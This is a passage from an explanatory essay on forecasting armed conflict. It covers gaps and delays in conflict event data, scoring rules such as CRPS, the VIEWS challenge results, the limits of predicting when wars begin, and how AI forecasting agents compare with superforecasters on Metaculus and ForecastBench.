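| Horizon | 3 to 14 months after the last data | 1 to 36 months | About 24 weeks |
| Uncertainty | 1,000 draws | Probabilities of passing thresholds | High and low scenarios |

What a model counts determines which dangers its users can see. The Economist reports that CAST correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings for July 2023 in Ceará, a Brazilian state where criminal factions were fighting each other. One correct forecast proves little about accuracy, but the case shows how CAST and VIEWS differ in scope. VIEWS's forecasts of deaths would leave out a battle between two gangs because no government took part. CAST gives a skirmish without casualties the same weight as a battle that kills hundreds.

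CAST sets its high and low scenarios by checking how far off its earlier forecasts for a province were and adding a margin that would have covered most of those errors. This works well where violence has risen and fallen before. But in a province that has always been peaceful, the forecasts have never been far off, so the margin will be narrow and the first serious outbreak will probably fall outside it.

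### What the records leave out

UCDP and ACLED employ people to read reports and enter events by hand. This should avoid many of the mistakes that the ICEWS software made, but these coders can only enter what somebody has reported. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, asked UCDP's coders how much the true death toll of an event was likely to differ from the recorded one. Their answers imply that an event with one recorded death killed about two people on average, and that an event with 100 recorded deaths killed about 130. These estimates are based on informed opinion rather than measurement, and they cover only the events that reached the database.

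Conflict datasets miss many violent events. Vesco and colleagues cite two studies of Afghanistan by the political scientist Nils Weidmann. In one, only 53% of events appeared in both the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and the US military's log. In the other, international news covered only 28.5% of deadly attacks by insurgents in 2008. UCDP also uses local news and reports from aid and human rights groups, so it probably misses less than the international press.

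Events missing from the database distort a forecasting model in two ways, because past violence is both the main predictor and the outcome to predict. Suppose militias and soldiers kill people every few months in a valley with no telephone mast and no reporter. The database has only zeros for the valley, and the model is trained on those zeros as both predictors and outcomes, so it forecasts peace. Forecasters who check the forecast against the same database will find it correct, because the killings are missing there too.

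Better reporting can also be hard to distinguish from more violence. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over mobile phones in Africa. Two scholars had found more recorded violence in areas with phone coverage and argued that phones helped armed groups to organise. Weidmann replied that phones also help witnesses to reach journalists. The two scholars then added invented events to the areas without coverage, as if up to a quarter of the violence there had gone unrecorded, and the link with phones remained. This makes their explanation more plausible, but if the true share of missing events is nearer to the Afghan figures, the question is still open. A forecaster who used phone coverage as a predictor could not be sure whether the model was detecting more violence or better reporting.

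The most recent data are the least complete. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every week for eleven months to see when each event first appeared. At the end of June 2024 the database had 445 events for the week of 17 June, and by December it had 870. More than half of all events appeared within two weeks. Events with many deaths appeared sooner, and those in countries with heavy government censorship took longer. In Sudan most reports came in within about five weeks, while in Cameroon delays of around three months were typical.

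This matters most for a system like CAST, which starts from the latest four weeks. The software was trained on periods for which nearly all the reports had arrived, but it forecasts from weeks for which many are still missing. A province where violence is getting worse can therefore look as if it is calming down, especially if the government censors the press. ACLED describes no correction for this in its account of the method. Razakason and colleagues suggest nowcasting, which means estimating the final count from how much earlier counts grew after they first appeared. Epidemiologists used it for late case reports during the coronavirus pandemic. This should be feasible because the delays are so regular, but each country would need its own correction.

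Delays also make models look a little too good in tests on past years. In the VIEWS challenge, the teams had UCDP's final figures for the years up to 2023 but only preliminary ones for the first four months of 2024. A model tested on 2018 probably had cleaner inputs than any forecaster could have had at the time.

### How to score a distribution

The VIEWS challenge ranked its entries by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole distribution was from what happened. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. It extends the Brier rule, which IARPA used for yes-or-no questions, to questions with a number as the answer. For every possible number of deaths x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the toll will be x or less. Once the true toll y is known, the right value of that probability is 0 for every x below y and 1 from y upwards. The score squares the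 gap between the forecast and the right value, and adds up the squares over all x:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

A forecast might give one cell a 90% probability of no deaths and a 10% probability of 20 deaths. F(x) is 0.9 from 0 up to 20, and 1 from there on. If nobody dies, the correct value is 1 from 0 onward, so the forecast is off by 0.1 between 0 and 20 and scores 0.1² × 20 = 0.2. If 20 people die, the correct value is 0 until 20, so the forecast is off by 0.9 over the same range and scores 0.9² × 20 = 16.2.

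A forecast that always predicts zero deaths scores a perfect 0 if nobody dies and 20 if 20 people do. Suppose the warning's 10% probability is right, so 20 people die in one of every ten such cells. The warning then scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 16.2 = 1.8 on average, and the forecast of zero scores 0.1 × 20 = 2.0. The warning's score is only 10% better, even though it gives a planner the exact location and size of the danger.

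On a real map the difference shrinks further. If the cell with the warning is one of a hundred, and both forecasters correctly predict zero for the other 99, the averages become 0.018 and 0.020. The Munich team's own model beat the best simple benchmark by only 0.007 on average. To judge whether gaps of this size mattered, the researchers simulated near-perfect forecasts and then spoiled a growing share of them by moving warnings from deadly cells to peaceful ones. Each 10% spoiled made the score worse by 0.018 to 0.027, depending on the year they imitated. By that measure, a lead of 0.007 corresponds to about three or four more correct warnings for every hundred deadly cell-months. The simulation cannot rule out luck, but the model also beat nearly all the benchmarks in each of six test years, which is better evidence against it.

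CRPS scores from different years aren't comparable either. The Munich model scored 0.13 for 2018 and 1.13 for 2022, mainly because far more people died in 2022. The score measures errors in the number of deaths, so a few very deadly months in a known war can affect it more than all new conflicts combined.

The challenge's organisers also used a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. They sorted death tolls into 11 ranges, such as 11 to 25, and added one artificial draw to each range so that a forecaster who had ruled out the true outcome would get a large penalty instead of an infinite one. Lower is again better. In the example above, the warning averages about 0.48 and the lazy forecast about 1.01, so the warning roughly halves this score, though it hardly changed the CRPS. The logarithmic score has a different weakness, which is that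 it ignores how far a wrong forecast was from the true outcome. When 20 people die, a forecaster who was certain of 30 deaths gets the same penalty as one who was certain of 900.

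## How well do statistical models foresee wars that have not begun?

Thirteen teams submitted a total of 24 sets of forecasts to the VIEWS challenge. They handed in their final versions in late June 2024, before the forecast year had begun, so nobody could tune a model to the outcomes. In February 2025 PRIO announced that "conflictology", a benchmark that takes almost no work to produce, was ahead for both countries and grid cells.

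Conflictology takes a place's death counts for the latest 12 months on record and treats them as 12 equally likely outcomes for each future month. If 60 people died in one of those months and nobody died in the other 11, the forecast is a 1-in-12 chance of 60 deaths and an 11-in-12 chance of none. Hegre and colleagues point out that meteorologists have long used past weather as a benchmark in the same way. They added conflictology on the scoring committee's advice after the challenge had begun, so they treated it as a point of comparison rather than a standard the entries had to beat. One team had built its entry on the same idea from the start.

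A model that Randahl and Vegelius (2024) had described a few months earlier, in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, ranked close behind it at country level. The model assigns each country to one of several states of conflict, estimates the probability of moving from one state to another, and draws death tolls to match each state. The Munich team's tree-based model came next at grid level.

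The final ranking is less clear. Mittermaier and colleagues reported in March 2026 that they came first, but only among the contributions. Conflictology, which copies the previous year's figures, was a benchmark and not a contribution. They could therefore have come first and still scored worse than Conflictology, and they don't say whether they did. It is still unclear whether any contribution beat it over the full twelve months.

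The Munich team's tests on earlier years look better for modelling. The table gives average CRPS scores at grid level, where lower is better.

| Year | Munich model | Always zero | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1444 | 0.1919 |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1154 | 0.1184 |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1319 | 0.1275 |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9398 | 0.9302 |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1375 | 1.1419 |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2236 | 0.5237 |

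The Munich model did best every year. In four of the six years conflictology did worse than a forecast of no deaths anywhere, and in 2023 its error was more than twice that forecast's. The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, was probably the cause of the 2023 error. It was extremely deadly shortly before the data ended in October 2022, and a peace agreement halted it in November. A forecast that copies last year's figures will miss the end of a war as well as the beginning. Conflictology does well when wars go on much as before, which may be why it was leading in early 2025.

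The gaps between the model's scores and the zero forecast's look small. The zero forecast's average score equals the average death toll, so its 0.1444 for 2018 represents about 22,700 deaths across the map, and its 1.1375 for 2022 about 179,000. In 2018 the Munich model removed a tenth of the zero forecast's error, roughly the same reduction as forecasting the exact toll in one of every ten deadly cell-months and zero in the rest. In 2022 it removed less than 1%, because neither the model nor any benchmark came close to forecasting that year's few enormous death tolls.

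Peaceful countries also complicate the comparison, because the Munich model always gives every cell a small probability of deaths. Of the 80 countries on its map, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years, so the zero forecast was perfect there and the model scored slightly worse each time. When the team ranked the model against five benchmarks in each country, it came fifth out of six on average, but first in countries that had violence during the year.

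Conflictology, which led the challenge in February 2025, is never penalised for this kind of caution, because it assigns zero probability to fighting in any place that has had none for 12 months. It therefore could not have warned of a war in a country that had been at peace for the past year.

### Why places are easier to predict than dates

Suppose a district has fighting in three months of every year, but never the same three. A model that has learned this will give it a 25% risk every month. The forecast is well calibrated and correctly ranks the district as more dangerous than its neighbours, but it does not help an aid agency decide whether to send a convoy in May or June, because it relies on lasting differences between places, which do not indicate when fighting will occur.

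Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, tested how much slow-changing facts about a country improve forecasts of conflict deaths. They trained random forests to forecast the next month's deaths in about 50 countries and checked the forecasts for 2018 to 2024. One version used only past deaths, with monthly totals for the last six months and a total for the last year. Adding income per head, type of regime, population and ethnic diversity reduced the average error by 0.2%, too little to distinguish from chance. A version without the monthly death counts had an error 30% higher. Even that result probably overstates how useful the slow-changing facts are, because this version still included the previous year's deaths, its most important predictor. The results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

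Their explanation is that violence largely results from earlier violence. An attack provokes a reprisal, and then both sides need time to replace their wounded and bring up supplies. In the countries they studied, bursts of killing often lasted two to five months. A country's regime score changes once a year at most, so it can't help a model tell the start of a burst from the lull after it. *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity*, a 2026 study of Middle Eastern countries, also found that a simple linear model of past events captured a substantial part of the pattern over time in most cases.

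Chadefaux and Schincariol illustrate the argument with a simple equation:

$$y_t=\rho\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Suppose a model sets each month's level of violence equal to a fixed fraction, ρ, of the previous month's level, plus a random shock. The best forecast for h months ahead is then today's level multiplied by ρ to the power h. If ρ is 0.8, about half of today's violence should remain after three months and about 7% after a year. If today's level is zero, the forecast is zero for every month to come. In this model, a country at peace can go to war only through a shock, which the model cannot predict.

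### The hard problem

Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, and they say their findings may not hold for the onset of conflict in countries that were at peace. Their result is good evidence about the next month of an existing war, but it has no bearing on whether slow-changing facts can help identify the next country where war will break out.

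Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, try to forecast outbreaks of conflict in countries with no recent violence. These outbreaks are hard to predict because they are rare and because the best predictor of conflict is recent violence. Mueller and Rauh look for a substitute in more than four million newspaper articles. Their software finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as words about court cases or troop movements, and treats each group as a topic. A random forest then estimates each country's risk of conflict from the mix of topics in news about it. They hope that newspapers begin to write differently about a country before anyone is killed there.

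Chadefaux and Schincariol doubt that such data will help much. News reports often appear after the event, so it can be hard to tell whether a change in the news predicts violence or describes it, and reporters cover some countries more than others. A team that included Mueller and Rauh entered the VIEWS challenge with a model that combined 15 news topics with past deaths, and PRIO did not name it among the leaders in February 2025. But the challenge was a poor test of the idea, because it scored death tolls, and most deaths occur in wars that are already well known.

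Deaths from conflict are heavily concentrated in a few countries. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which compares a newer model with VIEWS, 77 countries had at least one such death between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, Israel and the Palestinian territories 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14,537 and Sudan 10,506. All of these wars were under way before August 2024.

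In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues report that most of the models scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and that even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

The best evidence that the onset of war is partly predictable comes from the older work of the Political Instability Task Force, which relied mostly on slow-changing facts about countries. Its yearly lists of stable countries at risk covered most of the outbreaks that followed. Few of its warnings came true in the year forecast, so Chadefaux and Schincariol are right about timing when they write that such facts have shown limited performance even for first onsets. But a list that narrows the search to about 25 countries is still useful when there is no recent violence to go on. Chadefaux and Schincariol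 suggest using recent violence for short-term forecasts and slow-changing facts for long-term risk, which seems sensible.

### Should forecasters stop claiming to predict new wars?

Clionadh Raleigh, the head of ACLED, called on her colleagues in the April 2025 issue of its newsletter, *The Raleigh Report*, to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". By prediction she means forecasts for one to thirty years ahead, often of new wars. She does not object to warnings, which she defines as short-term statements based on patterns that analysts can already see, and she counts CAST as an example. Nobody, she writes, has ever predicted anything surprising about where or how much people will fight.

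She argues that modellers have let new methods replace knowledge about conflicts, such as who controls an armed group, how it pays its fighters and whether somebody important has just lost his job. She also suspects that long-range prediction is popular because people who forecast the next thirty years won't be asked what will happen next week. She calls trying to predict dates a fool's errand. For close to thirty years, people kept predicting that Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe was about to die or lose power.

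In one of her examples, India and Pakistan, she wrote that no model could improve on a casual observer's guess that the two would fight soon, and that planners would gain more from asking where India would strike and how much retaliation it would accept. The guess was easy by then, because gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April. India struck on 7 May. Still, the example shows a weakness of the monthly models, since one working with the data gap of the VIEWS challenge could not have taken the killings into account.

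*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the places and dates of past violence, beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on average precision for all three types of violence. Average precision is the share of warnings that prove right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for issuing a warning. VIEWS also used a large set of other data, including geography and protests. However, a forecast of no change remained competitive on the Brier score, which measures the error in forecast probabilities.

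*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with ShapeFinder, a model that searches for recurring patterns in space and time. Its example is the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells and ShapeFinder did so in 8, while 7 cells actually passed that threshold. An agency placing patrols or clinics would much prefer the shorter list if it contained the right cells. The totals do not show whether it did, and one border is a small sample.

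These results contradict Raleigh less than they seem to. The jihadist group al-Shabaab had been fighting in that border region for more than a decade, and a model that relies entirely on past violence has little information about places that have had none. The progress is in mapping existing wars. Raleigh goes too far, though, when she calls everything beyond the next six months to a year gambling, because a forecaster can know the odds of a war without knowing when it will start. For the EU's preventive work, it's enough that the countries near the top of its long-range ranking face a higher risk than the rest. Others can check such a ranking, but the present evidence doesn't support forecasts that name the year in which a peaceful country will go to war.

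### War between major powers

Most of this evidence comes from civil wars and insurgencies, but defence ministries most fear a war between major powers, and the same predictors do not work well for that. Infant mortality, for example, helps to separate fragile states from stable ones but is of little use in judging the risk of a war between the United States and China.

The more serious problem is the lack of cases. UCDP's monthly data begin in 1989, and no two major powers have fought each other openly since then, so a model trained on those data has no example of such a war to learn from. The long peace is also limited evidence of how small the risk is. If the risk had been 2% in each of the 36 years from 1990 to 2025, the chance of getting through all of them without such a war would still have been almost even. At 8% a year, it would have been about 5%. A planner therefore cannot tell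 from the record alone whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in thirty, and those two figures might justify very different defence budgets.

Researchers can get more cases by studying violent conflicts of any size between states. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) did so, and its best model used only the pattern of earlier conflicts among states. Adding other facts usually made the forecasts worse. The best score was slightly over 7% on a measure much like average precision, where a perfect model would score 100%. The study suggests that either chance plays so large a part that nobody could do much better with the available data, or scholars have overlooked a major cause of war. Its results cannot show which.

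Past fighting seems to be a better guide than most other facts to wars between states, as well as to wars within them. It is most useful for pairs such as India and Pakistan, which have fought repeatedly. For two major powers that have avoided war for decades, it mostly produces a forecast of more peace, which will be right every year until a war starts, when the error would be disastrous. Adding lesser clashes, such as a collision at sea, gives a model more cases to learn from, but the model then predicts clashes rather than wars. Most clashes stop well short of war, and the few that led to war involved different weapons and governments from those of the two powers.

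### Scarce data and individual decisions

In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They named two main obstacles. First, data are scarce and inconsistent, because crises are rare, their triggers can be random, and in some regions nobody collects the data. Second, crises depend on the decisions of individuals, who may act on impulse or seize an opportunity, and whose intentions are hard to work out even with good secret intelligence. Their judgement applied to the systems of early 2025, and they expected the technology to change quickly, so it may not hold for newer tools such as forecasting agents built on language models.

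More data would ease the first obstacle for civil wars, but hardly for wars between major powers. The second obstacle is more fundamental. CAS LMU's *Accounting for uncertainty when forecasting armed conflict*, the announcement of a lecture by Håvard Hegre of VIEWS, points out that deception, bluffing, overconfidence and sheer incompetence always play a part in decisions to use force. It quotes a saying that, in theories where governments act rationally, "war is in the error term". War harms both sides, so two governments that knew each other's strength and resolve could usually find a settlement that left both better off than fighting. They go to war when one of them hides something or misjudges the other. If outsiders could see the danger in public data, the governments could see it too, and might settle. The remaining causes of war are those nobody could see, and in a statistical model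 they end up in the error term, such as ε in Chadefaux and Schincariol's equation.

The argument that models cannot predict the timing of a decision is strongest when one person can carry it out alone and at once. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor, because no model could have predicted when he would act. But a ruler who plans an invasion has to move troops, fuel and field hospitals, and these movements can reveal his plan before he gives the order. American and British officials saw Russia's build-up and warned in public for weeks before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A model trained on monthly death counts would have missed the build-up.

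## How good are AI systems built on language models at forecasting crises?

A system built on a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take news reports of a military build-up into account. Researchers usually compare these systems with superforecasters, unusually accurate amateurs whom psychologists identified during IARPA's 2011–2015 forecasting tournament.

### The human standard

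The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament in all four years. At the end of each year, the psychologists called the most accurate 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and had them work together in elite teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the superforecasters' scores stayed high across hundreds of questions. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year.

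The project also ran experiments on its other volunteers. A short course that taught people to look first at several sets of comparable cases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. Volunteers randomly assigned to teams did better than those who worked alone. More than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgements. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that this surprised the researchers, who had expected training and teamwork to work mainly by reducing bias.

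The team then pooled the forecasts. Leaving aside the extra weight for recent forecasts and good track records, the formula converts each probability into odds, averages the odds on a logarithmic scale and multiplies the result by a number a:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=a\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If everybody answers 70% and a is 2, the pooled probability P is 84%. Raising the probability makes sense when people reach 70% for different reasons, because together they have more evidence than any one of them has. If they have all read the same article, a should be 1, which leaves P at 70%. The superforecasters shared so much information that their teams' forecasts did not need this adjustment.

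The pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, and their Brier scores were up to 60% better than those of the plain average of a control group's forecasts. The 86% is less impressive than it sounds because many political questions have an obvious likely answer, usually that nothing will change.

A more famous claim is that these amateurs beat intelligence analysts who had access to secrets. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a margin of 25% to 30%. The analysts traded on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability. The amateurs gave their probabilities directly. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, an account by the company that grew out of the project, acknowledges that a strict like-for-like comparison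 was impossible. The superforecasters also beat the project's own market of outsiders by about the same margin. So analysts with secrets seem to have done roughly as well as outsiders without them when both groups traded on a market, which makes the result less impressive for superforecasters than the popular version and suggests that the secrets gave the analysts little advantage.

### How a forecasting agent works

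A forecasting agent is a language model set up to research a question by itself and return a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, built by the company Cassi. Suppose an analyst asks it whether a neighbour's troops will cross the border before 31 December. The software first splits this into smaller questions, which might include how many troops are at the border, what their government wants and how earlier build-ups ended. It then writes search queries, retrieves recent material and discards whatever is out of date or irrelevant. Several language models each produce a forecast, and another model examines their reasoning and decides on a final probability.

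Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, a scenario in which the answer is no, and a scenario in which it is yes. The instructions also include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

AI agents can look up base rates that a person would have to guess. Telling the Future (2026), written by a human forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents on the Ethiopian election board's site.

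Noise is also easy to reduce, because developers can run an agent many times and combine the answers. The bot that won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament runs several searches in parallel and combines several forecasts. Suppose five runs on the border question give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%. The median is 7%, which is hardly affected by the 30% forecast. That is useful if the fifth run misread an old article, but it means losing the warning if that run was the only one to find a report about blood supplies.

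Developers can also rerun an agent on past questions, restricting it to data from before the outcome, and keep the changes that improve its forecasts. The results are poor evidence of accuracy, because the outcome may still appear in the model's training data or on an older web page that somebody has since updated. *AI Forecasting in 2026* treats this leakage as a reason to distrust claims of beating superforecasters on past questions. Tests are more convincing when they use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

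### How the best systems compare with the best people

Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison of bots with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions about events due by the end of May. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, pooled each group's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and compared the two groups.

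The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points a question. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% when the bots gave it 50%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, equivalent to 50.1% against 50%.

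| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear more than nine times in ten. The result is therefore no evidence that the professionals were better, but it does not prove that the two were equally good either. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of almost five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two points for the bots.

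Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Since the two teams were nearly level, pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the humans, perhaps because bots built by different people make different mistakes. An agency could benefit by buying forecasts from several suppliers, as long as all of them were good. In the summer test, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

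The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which covers two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from templates and databases, including ACLED's records of violence. "Market questions" come from Metaculus, two prediction markets and RAND's crowd forecasting programme. Forecasters receive a score on this index:

$$\text{index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{B}\right)$$

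B is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50 points, and a perfect one gets 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for the general public.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The project's own experiments had shown that teams do better. The Institute adjusts for question difficulty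 but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. ForecastBench had tested 527 AI systems and human groups by August 2026, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found none that had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown. The superforecasters had not beaten it either, so copying alone does not invalidate the finding of parity. But when an agency asks about an obscure border, the AI system will have no market price to copy.

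These objections apply less to Metaculus's test, in which the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same months. Together, the two tests support the conclusion that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people on general questions that are resolved within a few months.

The Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest that an AI system won for the first time on 5 September 2026, provides weaker evidence. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewards entrants for being closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favours a program that can revise every forecast every day. The win does show how cheap good forecasting has become.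 Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

None of these results is specific to conflict. The Institute's July announcement gives no separate score for the questions based on ACLED's data, and Metaculus's spring report breaks scores down by type of answer, not by topic. Geopolitics was one of 17 topics in the Metaculus test, so if the 99 shared questions were evenly spread, only about six were on geopolitics. ForecastBench has more material on conflict, but questions that software generates from counts of recorded violence probably measure skill at forecasting existing wars more than new ones.

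### What carries over to security work

Average scores are weak evidence of how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters. If 100 unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 13% chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who always answered 0% would then outscore one who always gave the correct 2%. Pooling forecasts can make this worse by shrinking small probabilities. If everyone in a group answers 5%, the Good Judgment formula with the parameter *a* set to 2 gives 0.3%, and a minister would probably never hear of the danger. Mellers and colleagues warn that too much of this adjustment can do harm when an event's historical record looks deceptively calm.

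Leaning towards the status quo has a similar drawback. It wins tournaments because most things stay the same, but it makes forecasters slow to recognise a break with the past. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single miss at 5% proves little, but according to the blog, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They might make the same mistake about a rivalry between major powers that had begun to change quickly.

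AI systems remain largely untested on long-range forecasts. The Cup's questions settle within four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the ForecastBench questions with known answers had very short horizons. Superforecasters also set a lower standard at longer horizons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about catastrophic risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. An AI system that matched superforecasters on those questions would therefore have done only about as well as the experts whom governments already consult.

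These tests also used no secret intelligence. IARPA's results suggest that such intelligence adds little to forecasts on the average political question, but one intercepted order could outweigh everything in the newspapers when the question is whether a surprise attack is coming. People and sensors have to collect such an order, and the agency then has to get it into a system that can use it. SCSP (2025), the American think tank that co-produced the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, expects agencies to overcome many of their technical problems by sorting out their data rather than through more AI research.

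Forecasting a crisis also requires thinking of the question to ask. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, which has worked for the British government, says the most advanced systems now write their own questions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Tournaments don't give points for writing good questions, so their results can't show how well the systems do this.

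The low price of language model forecasts may help more. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An agency could afford to ask every week, for every country, whether its leader will still be in office in two months. In December 2010 those questions would have covered Tunisia without anyone having to single it out. The first forecasts would probably still have been confident that its leader would stay, but the agency could have watched whether the probability changed as the protests spread.

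### If we impose sanctions, what follows?

Ministers usually want to know what will happen if they impose sanctions, send troops or do nothing. These questions call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional forecast is. Researchers at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. They were preparing a new test.

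Conditional forecasts are hard to score, because once a government has imposed sanctions, nobody can find out what would have happened without them. Even accurate ones can mislead. Suppose sanctions reduce the risk of an attack by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in tense situations and from 4% to 3% in calm ones. The two kinds of situation are equally common, but the government imposes sanctions in 80% of the tense ones and only 10% of the calm ones. Attacks then follow in 27% of the cases with sanctions and about 11% of those without. A minister given these two correct figures could wrongly conclude that sanctions more than double the risk, because the government mostly imposes them when an attack is already more likely.

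The remedy is to ask separately about tense and calm situations, and about each combination of the other facts that affect both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which would overwhelm a human team but would only require more computing from an AI system. At least one company is trying something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. Leaving out one important fact, such as a secret ultimatum, could bring the error back.

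The Institute's researchers are studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, which lets them compare the decision's true effect with the AI's forecast. A good result would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to real crises, because the game has fixed rules and a foreign ruler who expects sanctions can respond in ways no programmer provided for.

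### A 20% chance in Iran

In May 2026, during an uneasy truce between the United States and Iran, The Economist tried out RAND's Integrated Strategic Forecasting to find out whether a popular uprising was coming in Iran. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, higher than many experts would have estimated. This only partly answers the question, because a palace coup could replace the regime without an uprising, and an uprising could fail.

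The forecast used no classified information, and nobody vetted the inputs or the result, although people usually do when a government agency commissions a forecast. Anthony Vassalo, who is in charge of prediction technology at RAND, nevertheless calls the system "the better crystal ball". The article gives no record of the system's accuracy, and the forecast for Iran can hardly supply one. If the regime is still in power on 31 December, RAND can point out that it gave survival an 80% chance, and if the regime falls, that it gave this outcome a much higher probability than most experts did.

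The outcome will be stronger evidence about the system's forecasting if the regime falls than if it survives. RAND's system puts the chance of a fall at 20%. If an imaginary expert puts it at 5%, a fall would favour the system by four to one (0.20 divided by 0.05), while survival would favour the expert by only about 1.2 to one (0.95 divided by 0.80). After the regime survived, somebody who had trusted the two equally would give the expert a 54% chance of being the better forecaster. It would take ten unrelated forecasts like this, all ending in survival, to favour the expert by more than five to one.

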